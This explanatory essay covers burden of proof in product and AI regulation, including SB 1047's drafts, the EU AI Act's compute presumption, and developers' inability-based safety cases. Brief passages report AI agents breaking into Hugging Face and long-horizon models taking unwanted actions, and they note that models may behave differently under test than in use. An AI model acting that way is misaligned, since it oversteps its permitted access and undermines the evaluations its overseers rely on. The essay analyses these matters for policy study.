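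Thirty years without such a fire was some evidence of safety, but less than it seemed. Design changes in 1979 and 1989 had added to the danger, so when BAE finished the safety case in 2005, the aircraft had flown with all the flaws for only about 16 years. The assumption that the aircraft was safe also made the search for dangers less thorough, so BAE missed some it had not expected to find.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she thinks they should try to show how it could be unsafe. A regulator could also pay someone else to attack the argument. Cullen himself meant safety cases to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

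The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Claim | Who carries the burden | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | Maker | Well-controlled trials for effectiveness | No sale |
| US food additives | The additive is not harmful in its intended use | Maker, unless experts generally recognize it as safe | Reasonable certainty | No use in food |
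| US workplace limits after the Benzene case | Current exposure poses a significant risk | OSHA | More likely than not | The old limit stays |
| US existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | The risk is unreasonable and no milder measure is enough | EPA | Substantial evidence | Sale continues |
| REACH registration | The company has supplied the required data on hazards | Maker or importer | A complete file | No sale, though weak files often pass |
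| UK offshore safety case | The operator has reduced major risks as far as reasonably practicable | Operator | The regulator's acceptance | No operation |

### The precautionary principle

Laws such as REACH rest on the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version doesn't assign the burden of proof. Under it, officials may act on some evidence of danger, but a company need not prove that its product is safe.

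In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners signed the Wingspread Statement, which says that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. The European Commission took a more limited position in a communication in 2000. It noted that the law already makes companies prove that products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, it thought authorities could place the burden on the maker in particular cases, but not as a general rule. It also said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as scientists learn more.

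In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European court explained how much evidence an authority needs to ban a product. Farmers had long fed livestock small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Its own scientific committee had advised that the use posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only producer, argued that the EU had banned the product without proof.

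The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. They need a scientific assessment that adequately supports the existence of the risk, and they may depart from their experts' advice if they explain why and have evidence of comparable quality. They may not require a company to prove zero risk, since nobody can. The authority therefore has something like a burden of production, and once it meets that burden, the remaining uncertainty counts against the product.

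The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions carry risks too. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. If they block nuclear power, people may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both selling the product and banning it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers, often new or vivid ones, and ignore others.

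In the error-cost formula, his point is that R, the cost of wrongful restriction, is never zero. If R were zero, the threshold R/(R + A) would also be zero, and regulators should restrict anything with the slightest chance of harm. R can be hard to estimate. The cost of the asbestos ban, for example, depended partly on how dangerous the substitutes were.

Per Sandin and colleagues replied to such objections in 2002. They argued that the principle should apply to precautions as well as to products, so it does not recommend a ban that could do more damage than it prevents. This avoids the contradiction, but we then have to compare the danger of the product with the danger of the ban, much as Sunstein wants. Sunstein accepts the weaker Rio version and makes an exception for possible catastrophes. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, he thinks it may be reasonable to guard against the worst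 outcome, as long as the precaution does not itself risk a catastrophe or cost too much.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by wrongful restriction. New drug introductions in the United States had fallen from an average of about 40 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the drop to it.

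Peltzman then looked for the law's benefits. He reasoned that if many drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, doctors should soon have found out and stopped prescribing them, but he saw little sign of this in their sales. He concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

His estimate of the cost depends on what would have happened without the law, and the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a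 drug, which is a large effect but only part of the decline. British rules were tightening too, so the comparison may understate the effect of American regulation.

Peltzman's argument about benefits is weaker. The 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products lacked good evidence that they worked for any claimed use. Many had been on sale for years, so doctors had not driven them off the market as Peltzman expected. Some may still have worked, because the makers had the burden of proof and a drug failed the review if they could not supply good trials.

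Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to meet review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They measured the harm by the drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which they estimated had taken at most about 56,000 years of life. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Both findings may be right, since faster reviews can save lives overall even if some hurried decisions are bad.

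Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in 2019 how strong the evidence for a drug should be, depending on the disease it treats. In a typical trial, the FDA accepts about a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. The three researchers compared the harm of approving useless drugs with the harm of rejecting good ones. They concluded that the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. By their measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Their calculation leaves out the drugs that companies never develop because approval is hard to get. Kaplow counts the loss of such drugs as part of the harm of wrongful restriction. Including it would favor a looser standard, unless loosening the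 standard led companies to run worse trials.

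## Laws and bills that ask AI developers to show a capability is absent

A drug maker whose trials are inconclusive cannot sell the drug. In early 2024, California's legislators considered a milder rule for the largest AI models. A developer that could not show that its model lacked certain dangerous abilities could still train and sell it, but had to take a long list of precautions. By the time the bill reached the governor, it no longer required developers to show that any ability was absent. The European Union has a rule that requires a developer to argue a negative, though an easier one. Newer American state laws mostly require developers to publish what they do.

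### SB 1047 in March and April 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which the bill at first defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, plus any others likely to perform about as well. A legislative committee later estimated that this threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, sets out the first step. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

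- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 8, also required the developer to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for later modifications, including further training, giving the model tools or data, and removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. A developer therefore could not rely on its model's refusals, because a model that declined to discuss nerve agents but explained them well after the refusals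 were trained away would still have the capability.

This came close to asking developers to prove a negative with no limits. The word "reasonably" set some limit, but the bill gave no figure for the margin or for how much doubt could remain.

The April text also let a developer make the determination by comparing models instead of conducting an open-ended search for hazardous capabilities. The new model had to be no more capable in general than the model it was compared with, and it had to be one that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks. The comparison model could be either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that had already passed. This option helped only developers whose new model was weaker than an older one, and few companies spend heavily on training to produce a weaker model.

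A developer that made the determination had to send a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake was not a crime. The bill also excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had adopted the precautions. According to the Senate committee, this exception did not protect a developer that had relied on an unreasonable determination.

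A developer that could not make the determination had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. After training, it had to test the model and could then try again. It also could not train or release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms.

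A developer's tests might find nothing alarming while its biologists disagree about whether another month of training would enable the model to help someone make a pathogen. In that case, the developer cannot reasonably exclude the possibility, so it has to take the precautions. It can still release the model if they reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

The bill required developers to show that a capability was absent, but it let them judge their own evidence without having to convince an official. American food companies do much the same when they decide that an additive is generally recognized as safe. If the state's attorney general disagreed with a developer, he would have had to sue, and the usual civil rule would probably have required him to prove the violation.

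### From "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance"

During the spring, legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer could take the precautions without deciding whether its model qualified. The new name was more accurate, because a developer whose model qualified was excused from some duties, but the state did not declare the model safe.

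The June 5 amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed the standard, requiring the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under the amended text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

A reader could have taken the old wording as a demand for near certainty, because a one-in-a-thousand chance is still a possibility. The new wording, "reasonable assurance," ruled out that reading. Accountants use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence in a company's books. The bill, however, defined only what reasonable assurance was not, so it was unclear whether a developer had to be 95% sure or whether 80% was enough.

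The June text also reduced the number of developers who had to show anything. It now covered only models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and legislators dropped the clause about smaller models that performed as well. If another company retrained a model using more than 25% of the computing power that went into the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative, and that company could have duties of its own.

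A less conspicuous change concerned the baseline. In April, the test was how much harder the harm would be to cause without a covered model. The June version narrowed this to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". On a literal reading, this was circular, because a model's exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, and the definition of a hazardous capability depended on which models were exempt. The change might also have allowed danger to build up in small steps. If each new model made an attack only slightly easier than its exempt predecessor did, each might qualify for an exemption, even if the tenth made the attack far easier than it was at the start.

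### The end of the exemption

The exemption lasted only a few more weeks. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on June 18, proposed removing it.

One problem was timing. Developers first had to judge a model before training it, when they had nothing to examine and could offer only forecasts and comparisons with older models. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this put them in "a perpetual catch-22", because they needed to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination. The Chamber was wrong that training had to wait. Under the text it was criticizing, a developer without an exemption could train its model if it took the precautions and no unreasonable risk remained, and could claim the exemption after testing.

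The committee's other reason was that the whole bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky. The committee therefore saw little sense in exempting some of them from every later requirement.

The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to take precautions and assess its model. The developer now had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Because this claim was about risk, safeguards could count towards it. A developer might admit that its model could explain how to make a nerve agent, but argue that filters, user monitoring and protection against theft made misuse unlikely. Under the earlier text, these safeguards would not have shown that the capability was absent.

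The committee also tightened two other rules. It replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk with a plain prohibition, because it thought the old wording might only require developers to try their best. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This version came closer to premarket approval than any other considered here, although the auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed the law and would not have had to find the model harmless.

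Modifications by other people remained a problem because the original developer stayed responsible for versions retrained with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of such versions. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it estimated at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens. If both numbers are right, about one 65-millionth of the text used to build the model is enough to start changing its behavior. Such changes need not be dangerous, but a developer would have had to answer for a wide range of them that it never saw. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division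 adjust the thresholds from 2027.

### Reasonable care and the veto

By late August the bill had changed again and required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American injury cases and means the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation.

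The earlier drafts concerned the model's capabilities, while this duty concerned the developer's conduct. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly and finds no dangerous capability, and a criminal then discovers a method of misuse that no expert had foreseen. The claim that the model lacked the capability was false, but the company may still have taken reasonable care.

Developers still had to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor had to report on their compliance, but no longer had to certify a model before release. Legislators had removed the perjury penalty. The state could collect fines for most violations only if they had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

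The list of harms had also been narrowed to exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's actions had not caused or materially enabled. Going by the summary, judges would often ask whether the criminal could have done the same thing anyway.

| Version | What the developer had to establish | Standard | If the point stayed in doubt |
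|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | The model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one, even after modification | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | The developer takes precautions |
| June 5 | The same | "Reasonable assurance" | The developer takes precautions |
| June 18 amendments | Its protocol will keep it from producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable assurance" | The protocol is inadequate, and from 2028 an auditor could withhold the certificate |
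| Late August | It took reasonable care to prevent critical harm | What a reasonable person would have done | The attorney general probably loses the lawsuit |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. We can therefore infer little from his message about whether he would have accepted the original burden of proof for a different set of models.

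### Europe's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption, like the one that helped coal miners with ten years of service. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The model then counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties.

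A provider can work out in advance whether it will cross the line. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵,

which is well above the threshold. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, which can be before training starts.

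Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the law as it stood in July 2026, a provider may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not well enough supported and the provider has not been able to demonstrate the point, so doubt counts against the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains this procedure. There too, the provider is expected to demonstrate that its model is an exception.

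In July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads them as placing the burden of rebutting the presumption on the provider. The guidelines refer to the burden of "adducing evidence", which sounds more like a burden of production. But they do not bind the courts, and Article 52 requires the provider to demonstrate its claim, so the provider probably bears the burden of persuasion too.

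The guidelines also explain which arguments might succeed. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider can try to show that its model is weaker than those models. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also recommends describing other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, size, training data and the tools it will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the further a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, the more this will count against it.

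This is much easier to prove than the negative in California's first drafts. A provider can run its model and the leading ones on the same tests and compare the scores, without having to show that nobody could ever use its model to build a weapon. But the comparison is less informative about danger. The Commission expects the threshold to rise as the leading models improve, so abilities that would have made a model high-impact in 2024 might not do so two years later, even if they are still dangerous.

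The provider may not argue that its safeguards make the model safe. The European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider must then manage. The guidelines resemble the version of SB 1047 before June 18, 2024, under which safeguards could not help a developer show that a capability was absent. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows for arguments that a model is harmless "for other reasons", but it is hard to think of many such reasons once safeguards are excluded.

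A provider that loses the argument can still put its model on the market, but it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument. If the provider wins, the duties end when the Commission informs it of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond.

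The presumption does not apply below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk, but it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, for which it may use criteria in an annex to the Act. A small difference in training compute can therefore decide whether the provider or the Commission has to make its case first. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new, detailed and objective reasons.

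The threshold may put that burden on the wrong companies. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that developers can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student may take on many of the teacher's abilities, but the computing used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. A specialized model for biological research could also be dangerous, but the systemic-risk rules don't apply to it if it isn't general-purpose. As training runs grow, the Commission could also have to oversee many more models above the threshold.

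The European Commission appears not to have published any decision on an Article 52 argument. Frontier companies have little reason to make one, since they would have to tell a regulator that their model is worse than its rivals while telling customers the opposite. Most of the relevant providers have instead signed a code of practice for assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the Commission. The argument may appeal more to a company that has spent heavily on training and still fallen behind.

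Even after a model is classified, the Commission can require its provider to hand over documents showing that it complies with the EU AI Act, and can run its own evaluation of the model if these are not enough. The Commission gained the power to enforce providers' duties on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to August 24. Some concerned the safety and security of models, including evaluations by outsiders. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Showing that a model was tested properly does not show that it is harmless, and the Act does not require providers to show that it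 is.

### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The EU also bans some uses of AI outright. As Slaughter and May note, legislators in 2026 added "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, to the list of prohibited practices. The ban on these apps applies from December 2, 2026.

This kind of prohibition has no equivalent of the 10²⁵ threshold, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under general principles of EU law, an authority that wants to fine a company has to prove that the company broke the rules, and this should hold for the new ban too. That will often be fairly easy, because an investigator who uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and gets back a naked one has direct evidence of what the app does. A company that sells a general image generator will find it harder to be sure in advance that no customer can get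 such a picture out of it, because it can't test every possible prompt, and a developer worried about weapons has the same problem.

### State laws that require disclosure

A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

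SB 53 does not require a developer to show that a capability is absent. The developer whose biologists disagreed about the effect of further training can publish a summary that includes the disagreement and release the model the same day. The developer would break the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, and the attorney general would have to bring that case.

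But a developer can take on a heavier burden through its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises not to release a model until its tests have ruled out a certain capability, and then breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies have less to prove if they promise less, so the law may give cautious developers a reason to write vaguely.

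New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way as SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

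Illinois's SB 315 belongs with these disclosure and audit laws. An audit gives the public an outside check on the developer's own account. But confirming that a company ran the tests it promised doesn't establish what those tests prove. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its protocol exactly and that nobody knew whether the model was dangerous.

### Federal proposals and export controls

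In 2026 the debate moved to Washington, where the proposals differ in what a developer would have to do and when the government would have to prove its case. Before it was rewritten in November, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, combined licensed assessors with emergency powers. Licensing gives the government some control over who judges the evidence, a choice American food law has left largely to the companies. It does not settle who loses when the evidence is unclear. A model that needs an assessor's approval stays off the market while the assessor is undecided, but if the assessor only writes a report, the model stays available until an official acts on the report.

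Senators have discussed a different approach, in which the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it had taken reasonable steps. Like the last version of SB 1047, this approach focuses on the developer's conduct. But the developer would have to supply the proof on request, whereas under SB 1047 California's attorney general would have had to build a case. A company with good records could satisfy the Secretary even if its tests had left real doubt about the model.

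Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill that would put the burden of persuasion on the government. Like film censors after *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Commerce Department would have to go to court, and it would have to persuade a judge that there was an imminent risk. The developer whose biologists were divided would be safe under this draft, because a disagreement about what a model might do after another month of training is poor evidence that harm is imminent. That developer would have lost the exemption under California's first draft because of the same disagreement.

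The government can also restrict models without any of these bills. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came under export controls, which Congress did not design to test whether AI models are safe. Under these controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before it sends a technology abroad or, in many cases, shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company that disagrees has few ways to make the department prove its case.

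## How developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Until mid-2025, the leading AI companies justified releasing their models mainly by saying that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument like this, the developer claims that a model could not do a certain kind of harm even without any safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They offer it as a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could be false. They also list "defeaters", or ways a step of the argument could fail.

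### From the claim to the tests

The developer's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they give no number because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to one. A sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years of use without such an event to show that the risk was that low, so the developer has to rely on other evidence.

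The next step is to divide cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for new kinds after release and take the model offline if necessary. This part of the argument fails if the damage happens faster than the developer can respond, if the developer has published the model's weights and cannot take them back, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

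Using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some of the company's staff use a model built for long tasks. They saw failures that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. These failures were unwanted actions by the model, not attacks by its users, but a developer that relies on monitoring assumes it will notice both.

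For familiar attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with no security training who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. The developer claims that the AI cannot "uplift" this person, meaning make them as effective as someone on the next level up, whom Goemans and colleagues call a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that cannot help with a simple attack probably cannot help with a difficult one.

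That inference depends on the list of risk models being complete, but governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list may omit them. It also assumes that a model that fails at simple attacks can't help with sophisticated ones. AI models often have uneven abilities, so one might fail at a simple attack and still be useful for part of a sophisticated one.

Testers can't have a novice attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. In the template, these are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests the ability to find flaws, and another tests the ability to exploit them.

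Suppose untrained people solve 4 of 40 challenges with only a search engine, and apprentices solve 16. If untrained people who use the AI solve 8, it has helped them, but not enough to match the apprentices. The developer can then say that the AI is below the threshold.

This argument assumes that people who cannot solve the challenges could not carry out the real attack either. The comparison scores may also be wrong, since paid volunteers may try less hard than criminals. A company that wants to release its model has a motive to choose challenges the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the company's choice of challenges.

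They also acknowledge that the template considers how skilled attackers become but not how many attacks they carry out. An AI that doubles the number of challenges a novice can solve passes the test, but if thousands of novices use it, there could be many more successful attacks.

### From the test results back to the claim

Testers can watch people use the AI, or they can let it attempt the test tasks on its own with supporting software. They need the second method because an attacker with some technical skill could build similar software. With either method, they have to show that their tests brought out what the AI can do. This is called the problem of elicitation.

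How hard testers must try to elicit a dangerous capability depends on the attacker's skill. Goemans and colleagues think modest effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a highly skilled one, testers should improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune the AI (train it further on examples of the task) until more effort brings little improvement. Weak elicitation can give very misleading results, as it did in the first tests of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows.

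Even excellent testers may lack data or techniques that attackers have. A government might own a private collection of software flaws to use in fine-tuning, and people who discover better techniques may not publish them. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. A model may also behave differently under test than in use, in which case testers would learn less from its scores than they think.

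The developer can support the main claim only if all of these steps hold. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though adding probabilities is a goal for later versions. If an argument rests on six independent assumptions and the developer is 90% sure of each, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If one is false, the argument no longer shows that the AI is safe, though the AI may still be safe.

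Goemans and colleagues think completeness may be the main difficulty. A developer can check whether it ran a test properly, but has no comparable way to check whether it has thought of every risk model. The template contains no evidence for its assumption that the developer has identified every important way of underestimating the AI.

### Four kinds of argument

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that Buhl and colleagues take from *Safety Cases*. The table applies each to the power grid.

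| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not help anyone attack the grid, even without safeguards |
| Control | The AI might be able to help, but filters, monitoring and other measures prevent it |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could help, but it reliably behaves well and will not |
| Deference | Other AI systems, which we have reason to trust, have checked that it is safe |

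In all four cases, Buhl and colleagues place the burden of persuasion on the developer by assuming the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer can lighten this burden by limiting its claim. In their sketch, the safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, and for some further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

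They expected early safety cases to rely on inability, because developers already knew how to test for dangerous capabilities. They also predicted that this would not last. If models keep improving, they will eventually cross the thresholds, and even careful testing can't then show that the capability is absent. Developers would have to turn to the other arguments, which had no well-established methods, at a time when mistakes had become more dangerous.

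### "Cannot rule out"

The change began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company's policy at the time required stricter safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard, for any model that had reached certain thresholds. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also required them for any model that the company had not yet determined was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards while it continued testing.

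Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that, because Opus 4 did better on tests, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not say that the model would help them. If it had required proof of danger before acting, the same results would have left Opus 4 with the weaker safeguards. The first drafts of California's SB 1047 treated doubt in much the same way.

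OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it gave its ChatGPT Agent a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. That level covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. In December, the company extended this approach to models it had not yet built, planning as though they could pose a "High" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg Government).

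On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level up, "Critical", for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then applied its strictest controls to work on Astra and paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

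The company had separately paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those decisions also followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to doubt about Astra's capabilities.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with safeguards against misuse. Developers have thus sometimes released a model when they were unsure whether it had a dangerous capability, and even after confirming that it did. They usually respond to either finding by adding safeguards.

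This makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose that, in the error-cost formula, wrongful release would cost 99 and keeping a harmless model off the market would cost 11. The model should then be kept off the market if the probability that it is harmful is above 11/110, or 10%. If unnecessary safeguards would cost 1, and safeguards would prevent all of the harm, the threshold for adding them is 1/100, or 1%. A developer that is 95% sure its model is harmless should therefore release it with safeguards, because the remaining 5% falls between the two thresholds. Real safeguards do not prevent all of the harm, so the threshold for adding them would be somewhat higher.

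When developers can no longer rule out one level of dangerous capability, they still argue that a model falls short of the higher levels. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Opus 4 did not need the next standard, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so before releasing a model at the level below. A spokesperson replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Still, without a public definition, outsiders can hardly assess the claim that a model does not need ASL-4. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic likewise treats one weapons threshold as reached and a higher one as not reached.

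### A trial that found no significant difference

A developer might try to rule out a capability by measuring directly how much a model helps people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public attempt to do this in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

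The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They got a list of goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them protocols or taught them techniques. The inventory also included materials they did not need. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI models making success about a quarter as likely, or more than twice as likely.

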